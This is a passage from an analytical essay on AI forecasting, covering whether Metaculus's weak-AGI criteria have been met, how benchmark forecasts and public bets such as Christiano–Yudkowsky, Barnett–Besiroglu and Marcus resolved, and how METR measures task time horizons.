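*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports the strongest candidate for a pass. They recruited 284 people, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with another participant and one with an AI, and then chose which was the human. Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Judges picked it as the human 73% of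 the time, above the 50% expected by chance, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions, which is not reliably different from chance. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so the judges were not merely guessing.

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a computer from a person after five minutes. GPT-4.5 comfortably beat that standard, as the judges were right about it 27% of the time.

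It is less clear whether GPT-4.5 would have won a silver medal. In the contest's later years, judges had about 25 minutes for each round, five times as long as the judges who tested GPT-4.5. Those who tested GPT-4.5 were also ordinary people, and most of them made small talk. Without the persona instructions, its win rate fell to 36%. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four weak AGI clauses because it alone is adversarial. A practised judge can look for weaknesses and reuse whatever worked last time, whereas the questions in an exam stay the same.

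A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money prediction market that requires a test of at least two hours, made the same point about length but still considered the result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. Metaculus users have distinguished more sharply between easy and hard versions. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with the forecast at 60%. In October 2025, seven months after the GPT-4.5 result, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still May 2029.

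A lenient reader could therefore say that GPT-4.5 met the weak AGI clause in March 2025, though a strict reader would want longer conversations with experienced judges. Models have improved a lot since then and may well be able to meet the strict version, but the GPT-4.5 study does not establish that.

### Common sense and school mathematics

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, posted that the Atari game was the only weak AGI criterion not yet met, according to Blockchain.News. In March he posted a version of the list that credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd criterion and GPT-4 with meeting the SAT criterion, according to the summary in Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). His conclusion is roughly right, but the published scores are less clear-cut than his list suggests.

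A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original set in 2020. But the clause requires a robust version and gives WinoGrande as an example, a larger set filtered to remove questions that a model could answer from word associations. GPT-3 scored 78% on WinoGrande, so the usual claim that it met this clause is wrong. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, also short of the 90% threshold. Google had passed 90% in 2022 with a model trained specifically on the task. The leading companies have since largely stopped reporting WinoGrande scores, because the test became too easy to show differences between their models. It would be very surprising if the best models of 2026 scored below 90%.

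The SAT score is simpler to assess. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, about the 89th percentile, and current models do research mathematics. The conditions are harder to satisfy. The clause requires the model to work only from images of the exam pages, but OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text, with images only for questions that included a figure. Later models read page images easily. However, the clause also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and modern training sets cover so much of the web that they almost certainly contain more. This limit was a reasonable way to rule out memorisation when Metaculus wrote the question in 2020, but companies no longer build general models that way, so a judge who applied the clause literally could keep the question open indefinitely.

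### Montezuma's Revenge

In the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of ladders, ropes and traps. The explorer has to climb down, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points, and one badly timed jump is fatal. A program that learns by trial and error, with points as its reward, therefore has almost nothing to learn from at the start.

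Specialised programs solved the game years ago, but with far more practice than the clause allows. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. DeepMind's Agent57, which in 2020 became the first program to beat a human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, needed nearly 80 billion frames to do so, about 3,700 times the limit. A faster successor in 2022 needed 390 million, 18 times the limit. Those figures are for beating the benchmark on every game, not for exploring 24 rooms of this one, but they show why the clause includes a time limit, which tests whether a system can learn about as quickly as a person.

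General models have knowledge that Agent57 lacked, such as what keys and skulls are for, but so far this has not been enough. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on Montezuma's Revenge and six other Atari games, without any training on them. GPT-4o correctly identified the need to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. *AtariBench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest on average, and random button-pressing ranked near the bottom. But each run lasted only 30 seconds, far too short to show whether a model can learn a game over many hours.

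Claude's record on Pokémon is probably the closest thing to a pass. According to *hurtling through 2026*, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, in about 112,000 steps. The game is a long adventure that requires exploring a map and keeping track of plans, and Claude's earlier attempts at it had become a well-known example of what language models could not do.

Claude's Pokémon run differs from the Atari clause in three ways. Pokémon waits for the player, so a model can think for a minute about each move and lose nothing, while the skull in Montezuma's Revenge keeps rolling. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* also points out that the Pokémon project supplies tools made for that game, including one that finds a path across the map. AI Village, which runs public experiments with AI agents, gave seven earlier agents only an ordinary Linux computer and a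 week to complete as many games as they could, and they won none. Finally, the Pokémon run had no limit on playing time. Spread over 100 hours, 112,000 steps would leave 3.2 seconds for each.

Later results from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weaken some of these objections. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. In January, Kenny had thought a win would require a carefully handmade harness, the software that connects a model to a game, but Astra wrote its own. However, NetHack also waits for the player to move, and Astra played it through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code.

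ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is better evidence about learning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so a model cannot rely on walkthroughs it has read. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If the harness makes that much difference, one failed attempt at Montezuma's Revenge would not prove much about the model.

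Games that require quick movement have given mixed results, and a model that can work out a new game's rules faster than most people may still be poor at timing its movements. Astra completed Portal, a first-person puzzle game, though tbreak notes that the game's rooms and solutions are documented in detail and that a person would normally finish it in an afternoon. In Minecraft, Astra got further than any earlier AI, but Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that it had not finished after 141 hours.

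### The general AI question

The harder question is further from being settled, mostly because of two of its clauses. One requires a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, and judges must ask difficult questions designed to unmask the machine. The GPT-4.5 study had none of these features, so it is weak evidence on whether this clause has been met. One well-designed demonstration would be enough, but someone would have to organise it for the purpose.

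The model car criterion tests robotics. The system may have any suitable robot body and human-readable instructions, and here too one demonstration would be enough. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported tests in which language models controlled robots, including an arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, through high-level instructions in some cases and direct motor commands in others. The tests examined whether a model can perceive a scene and issue actions that reliably change it, which is much more basic than building a detailed scale model. No general system is known to have built the model car.

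One criterion is a score of 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced APPS in 2021, the best model they tried solved fewer than 1% of these problems. Today's models write much of the leading companies' software, so they should easily reach 90%, but companies now use harder benchmarks and rarely publish an APPS score. On MMLU, OpenAI's first reasoning models averaged above the required 90% in 2024. The requirement of 75% in every subject is harder to meet, partly because the exam contains mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly could score below 75%.

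The general AI question now depends on two demonstrations that are expensive to arrange, one of which needs a capable robot. In late 2022 the median forecast was 2040, which is consistent with no robot having assembled the model car yet.

### Do the unmet clauses show that forecasters overreacted?

Some of the dates in the updated forecasts have arrived, and the weak AGI question is still open. In 2023, The Decoder reported a Metaculus median of January 2026. The Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025 when Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. One Manifold trader correctly bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the rule requiring a unified system.

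But these medians date from after the 2022 updates, which put weak AGI in 2028. Mollick also wrote in March that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News's summary. The recorded medians do not support this, since the most recent one gives a slightly earlier date than the October 2022 median.

The open question still counts for something. If the chance of weak AGI is the same every year, a median in mid-2028 gave it about a 39% chance of arriving by now, and the old median of 2047 would have given it about 11%. The likelihood ratio of the newer forecast to the older one is then

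(1 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.69.

Taken together, the clauses support a date near 2028 much better than one in the 2040s. Someone initially undecided between the two forecasts who knew only that the question was still open should now favour the older one by about 60 to 40. But the other three clauses are met or nearly so, two of them since 2023 or earlier on any generous reading, which should have greatly surprised a forecaster who expected to wait until 2047.

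A system may also already be able to pass without anyone having checked, since a company has little to gain from paying to test one on a 1984 video game. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the rules, under which the question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or when its developers make a confident, credible statement that it meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he thought "we're there". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, neither gave a definition or named a test, so neither statement would settle a Metaculus question.

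The lack of a reported pass may only mean that no one has made a serious attempt. General models have done poorly at Atari games, but GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, *AtariBench* stopped each game after half a minute, and there seems to be no published attempt that gave one of this autumn's models the full 100 hours. The clause allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that a tester could pause the game while the model thinks. That would remove much of the difficulty with timing. However, enthusiasts had Astra playing NetHack, Portal and Minecraft within weeks of its release, and failed attempts are less likely to be written up than successes, so someone may already have tried and failed. If nobody has reported a pass by the middle of 2027, a lack of attempts will be a much less plausible explanation.

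Metaculus users seem to have expected AI to learn the game soon. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, far stricter than the weak AGI question's 100 hours. In November 2025 its 62 forecasters gave a median of April 2026, a year and a half before the median for weak AGI as a whole. Perhaps they expected a specialised program to succeed first, or perhaps some of the forecasts were old. Otherwise they must have expected most of the delay to come from the other criteria, or from waiting for somebody to run all four tests on one system.

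Gato was relevant to that last requirement. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question resolved in spirit since 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57, but those were two separate systems and neither could do what the other did. Gato combined the two skills in one network, which removed a real reason for expecting a late date.

DeepMind trained Gato to imitate recordings of specialised programs that had already mastered their games through enormous amounts of practice, so it did not show that such a network could learn a game quickly. The forecaster who moved to 2026 because of Gato was right that combining the skills would not be the obstacle, because single models now routinely chat, read exam pages and play games. The part that remains is learning Montezuma's Revenge within the time limit, and Gato was hardly evidence about that. Forecasters who treated Gato as progress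 on the whole clause overreacted, but only to one result and by a few years.

### What a pass would show

A system that met all the weak AGI clauses would be general in a sense that no system was in 2022, because it could hold a conversation, use common sense, do school mathematics and teach itself a game without a separate program for each. But a typical student can do most of these things, and although three of the four have been more or less within reach since GPT-4.5, no laboratory has been able to replace its staff with that model. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize likewise does not regard even a perfect score on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as proof of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' objection that Astra's record scores owe more to heavily optimised prompts than to general intelligence.

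Passing the general AI clauses would mean more, because a judge can explore almost any subject in a two-hour interrogation and assembling the model car requires physical skill. Even so, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could meet them all. The few people who traded on that market put a 76% chance on the market's creator judging that the winning system falls short of AGI.

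The criteria can also be too strict. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, so a system that outperformed most professionals at desk work could meet it but fail Metaculus's general AGI question because it couldn't assemble a model Ferrari. It could even fail the weak AGI question if it hadn't learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, or if its training data included more than ten SAT exams.

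## Predictions and bets that have come due

The questions about AGI itself are still open, but forecasters in 2021 and 2022 also made many shorter-term predictions about exam scores, competition medals and household robots. Enough of these have come due to check whether people who moved their timelines in 2022 anticipated the next few years better than people who did not.

### Benchmark scores before and after Minerva

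In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in every year from 2022 to 2025. Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, ran the contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark.

The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the two best-known benchmarks, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, where the best score at the time of the forecast was 6.9%, they expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Minerva scored 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, but the best system scored about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions, so the forecasters had also been overconfident.

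Google happened to publish Minerva on the day the forecasts were due. If it had published a day later, the miss on MATH would not have shown up for another year. But Samotsvety, the team with the strong record, did little better. Steinhardt had paid it about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. This means Samotsvety had given AI only about a one in four chance of beating that score by 2026. Steinhardt himself had found Hypermind's forecast of just over 50% for 2025 surprisingly high.

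The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, though Lifland, who took part, thought Minerva's score would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. A commenter pointed out that researchers had tried few models on MATH by then, so the low starting score was weak evidence of how hard the test was. The forecasts also erred in both directions. Progress on recognising actions in video was somewhat faster than forecast, while progress on classifying images altered to fool the system was somewhat slower.

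The second year was a better test of whether updating helped, because forecasters now knew about Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus community expected a little more progress than he did and scored slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median MMLU forecast for summer 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2%.

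Two benchmarks are a small sample, but Steinhardt and the Metaculus users had changed their expectations a good deal by July 2022, and a year later their forecasts looked about right. On MMLU, the people who had changed their expectations less repeated the previous year's mistake.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters' AGI dates from 2022 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also asked many short-range questions. Between June and October that year, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute took them through four stages of forecasting and debate, and rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other people's predictions. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October, so they had four months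 to take Minerva into account.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI benchmarks or competitions, including one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best school students. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

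| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The specialists' probabilities were higher than the superforecasters' by a factor of about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the IMO. Better language models drove all four outcomes, so the outcomes weren't independent, and multiplying the four ratios to get about 65 would overstate the evidence for the specialists' view of AI. Counting the results as one surprise gives a more reasonable likelihood ratio of about 3. This modestly supports the specialists' earlier median date for advanced AI, which was 2046,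 compared with 2060 for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' first answers were further off. According to Steinhardt, their initial forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, because they had not foreseen Minerva. They raised the forecast a lot in the later stages, but it was still too low. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either side's views on the larger questions.

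The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in green technology, so their error was specific to AI rather than part of a general tendency to underestimate change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was about 10,000. The specialists were even more optimistic on both questions.

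Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such formulas. A person can therefore do well on short-range questions without any special insight into where a technology is going.

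### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the IMO

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, had already disagreed in public about whether AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In November 2021 Christiano put the chance of a win at any contest from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem at any of those contests at 4%. He recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) and said in advance what he would conclude from each result.

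No money was involved. Christiano proposed that a gold medal should earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which means doubling the weight of his views relative to Christiano's, because 16% is twice 8%. Without a gold medal, Christiano would gain a factor of only

(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) = 1.1.

Christiano also said that a gold medal would be fairly significant evidence for earlier TAI and might raise his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds from 1/3 to 2/3, so he too treated the result as about twice as likely in a world where TAI comes by 2040 than in one where it doesn't. His estimate is unusually good evidence of how much the medal should change timelines, because he wrote it down more than three years before anyone knew the result.

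In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. But he had said he would update less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, and no system solved problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal revealed little new ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Problem 6 was among the three hardest since 2000, and only one other year in that period had so many easier problems. Christiano had said in 2022 that with four contests to choose from, one would quite likely have an easy set.

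The medal came partly from a lucky draw of problems, and his 4% prediction about the hardest problem held up. One contest later, in July 2026, several AI systems earned perfect scores at the IMO, which meant solving the hardest problem too.

### The bet against short timelines

On 9 April 2022 two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, answered the LessWrong post that had called for a fire alarm over short timelines. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026:

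- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a single training run that used more than 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS
- a gold medal at the IMO
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

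They also offered a version that ran to 2030, in which a taker risked $3,000 to win $1,000. It made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two or more of the events would happen. Readers objected that the post's author had put the chance of dangerous AI within seven years at just over 30%, and so could consistently refuse the bet. Money is also worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe, and locking up $3,000 for nearly eight years to gain $1,000 is a poor investment. Two people accepted, but the low number is weak evidence of how many believed in short timelines.

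Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, long before the deadlines. Barnett thought he would almost certainly lose, though he had not technically lost yet. AI has since passed 90% on MATH and won gold at the IMO, which would have been enough for the takers to win.

Barnett wrote that his bet had been a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines, because he had not looked closely at the tests. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and scores were already climbing towards 90%. About four-fifths of the MATH problems needed only routine methods. Programs could pass the checks in APPS without being correct. Training computation had been doubling every six months, and that trend alone would have met the computing condition. He also thought he had set the driving standard too low, since most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The only condition he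 still stood by was the dishwashing robot.

Losing a bet at even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster, since it should happen about half the time. The reasons Barnett lost are more informative. Several of the trends that led to his loss were already visible in April 2022, so someone who extrapolated them that month and shortened their timelines would have been reasoning well. But he also concluded that some of the tests measured less than he had thought, which would make passing them a smaller step towards AGI.

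### Marcus's five predictions for 2029

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, did not shorten his timelines in 2022. At the end of May, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus published *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. He offered to bet $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two. Other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

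The deadline is more than two years away. The forecasts in the table come from saved copies of Metaculus pages, so they are out of date and probably too low for the software tasks.

| What AI would be unable to do in 2029 | Metaculus forecast that AI will do it before 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, conflicts and motives | | Probably within reach |
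| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 99% (January 2025) | Probably met, depending on how strictly one reads "reliably" |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | 26% (July 2025) | Not shown |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | 88% (October 2024) | AI writes programs of this length, but "bug-free" is nearly impossible to test |
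| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check | 90% (January 2025) | AI writes checkable proofs of new results; doing so for any published proof is not shown |

The wording matters a lot for the two technical tasks. A prediction market on the fourth item, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, dropped the words "bug-free" because its creator considered them untestable. Traders gave the softer version an 80% chance.

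The cooking task is much further off. The criteria, reproduced in Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, require a robot to prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes across three kitchens that it did not see in training, and to fail no more than 1% of the time. In July 2025, the question's 302 forecasters gave this about a one in four chance.

Marcus will probably lose on his original terms. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that by January 2025 users gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of the five tasks before 2030. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. That condition would have helped him in 2022, but one general model can now work with text, video and code. His best remaining defence is that AI is unreliable. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, still listed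 making things up among the failings that separate machines from people.

Marcus has done better with shorter deadlines and harder tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes his bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks came from the 2022 list. Brundage bet that it would, and stands to lose $20,000 or win $2,000 for charity, so he needed to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. Metaculus users put his chance at 17% in January 2025. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, scored this as correct.

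### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has also asked researchers when AI would reach particular milestones, and some of their predictions were too early while others were too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared some early survey answers with what had happened by 2023. Researchers had expected AI to beat the best players of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, by 2020, and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but neither had happened. They had expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021.

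A more recent forecast looks like the largest miss. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, AI reached this milestone 21 months after the survey instead of the expected thirty years or so.

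These respondents had published at leading AI conferences and answered after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, so ignorance of the field does not explain the error. Hardly anyone else did well on this question. Todd, who expected AGI sooner than most, had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the advance in mathematics, and Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

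### Did forecasters keep underestimating AI?

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict several benchmark scores for the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median benchmark forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Score when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
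|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were also realistic about their uncertainty, as between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark.

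The FrontierMath forecasts raise the same questions as the 2022 timeline updates, on a smaller scale. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People overreacted to the announcement, but their forecasts still improved. The median forecast was around 30% below the final score before the announcement and around 10% above it afterward.

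The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, includes many people who expect AGI later, and it kept underestimating AI progress. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April.

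Todd gave two reasons for his own misses. First, progress sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would then settle halfway between the old and new trends, but it stayed on the new one. Second, he misread low scores. When a score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI that scores 2% on a test may be much closer to solving it than it looks. This second mistake probably also explains part of the surprise over MATH in 2022.

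In January 2026 Cotra made predictions about a wider range of tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, so she expected it to do roughly five of the ten. She scored the predictions in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. She judged that AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest IMO problem, and that it could probably make a simple interactive story game. She also counted a publishable mathematics paper as achieved in spirit, since AI had found the proofs but might not explain them well enough for a journal.

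AI was doing less well on other tasks. Cotra could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. On a generous count, AI had managed four of the expected five tasks with about 60% of the period gone. That fits her estimate that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, though mostly because of progress in mathematics.

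*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was one of the few prominent forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd reports that developments have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In February the AI Futures Project had put the figure at about 65%, according to a reader's comment on its blog, so the gap seems to have narrowed. If developments moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace throughout, an event it places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. However, much of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development in 2027, which its accuracy about 2025 and 2026 does not test.

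### Forecasts that came out too early

Some people expected far too much. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* rated his earlier forecast mostly false. It also scored a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025, which did not happen. Another prediction it scored was an offer to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025, with AGI defined as matching the programmer who made the offer at proving theorems on a computer.

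The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic as well, but Todd found that their errors were fairly small. When they promised something within six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) also mentions a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. If that is right, the large underestimates began with the forecasts made in 2021. Forecasters may have lowered their expectations after earlier disappointments just as progress in language and mathematics sped up.

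The failed forecasts count less against the 2022 updates than they might seem to, because forecasters who moved their AGI dates that year mostly moved them to 2028 or later, not to 2025. Forecasters usually underestimated progress in text, code and mathematics, and overestimated it in robotics, driving and games that need quick reactions. The 2022 updates that relied on language models improving have held up well, unlike those that assumed robots would keep pace.

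### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Epoch AI found almost no connection in the AI Digest forecasts between how accurately people predicted benchmark scores and when they expected AGI. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted more progress on the benchmarks than people with later dates, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39).

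About 90% of the people in this survey expected human-level machines by 2040, so most of those with "later" dates meant the 2030s. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the far wider gap between Metaculus users and superforecasters in 2022. The 2022 tournament covered a wider range of opinion, and the group with earlier dates did better on its AI questions.

Even so, accuracy about benchmarks could never settle the matter, because an AGI date depends on two quantities:

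time until AGI = time until AI masters the tests + time from there to AGI.

Two people can make the same benchmark forecast and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Both might expect AI to master today's tests in two years, for example, while one expects AGI three years after that and the other thirty. Epoch AI sees this kind of disagreement between Lifland, who had a median of about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AGI is decades away. When Barnett conceded his bet, he said that over two years his date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his date for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

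The tests also tend to favour AI. A forecasting question needs a checkable outcome, and companies can train models most easily on tasks that have one. Cotra pointed out that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. According to Epoch AI, the research tasks in RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A model can therefore match human experts on RE-Bench long before it can replace them in real research.

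The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in its 2022 tournament and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so they give no reason to trust either camp's long-range views on the basis of its short-range record. This is only indirect evidence about AGI timelines, because only some of the questions concerned AI and the long-range beliefs were about catastrophe, not when AGI would arrive.

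People who disagree about AI have started to bet on its effects. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of that is above 20%.

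## What capability tests measured from GPT-4 to agents

Most of the tests behind those bets and surveys can track progress over only part of the period since 2022. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would have scored close to zero on FrontierMath, and today's models score near the maximum on MMLU. The best available scale for comparing models this far apart is METR's time horizon, which covers models going back to 2019.

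### How METR measures a time horizon

AI agents often fail at long tasks even when they can do each step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) based a measure of progress on this observation. If the difficulty lies in combining steps, the time a task takes a person should predict whether an AI will complete it. METR found that it did, at least for software and reasoning problems.

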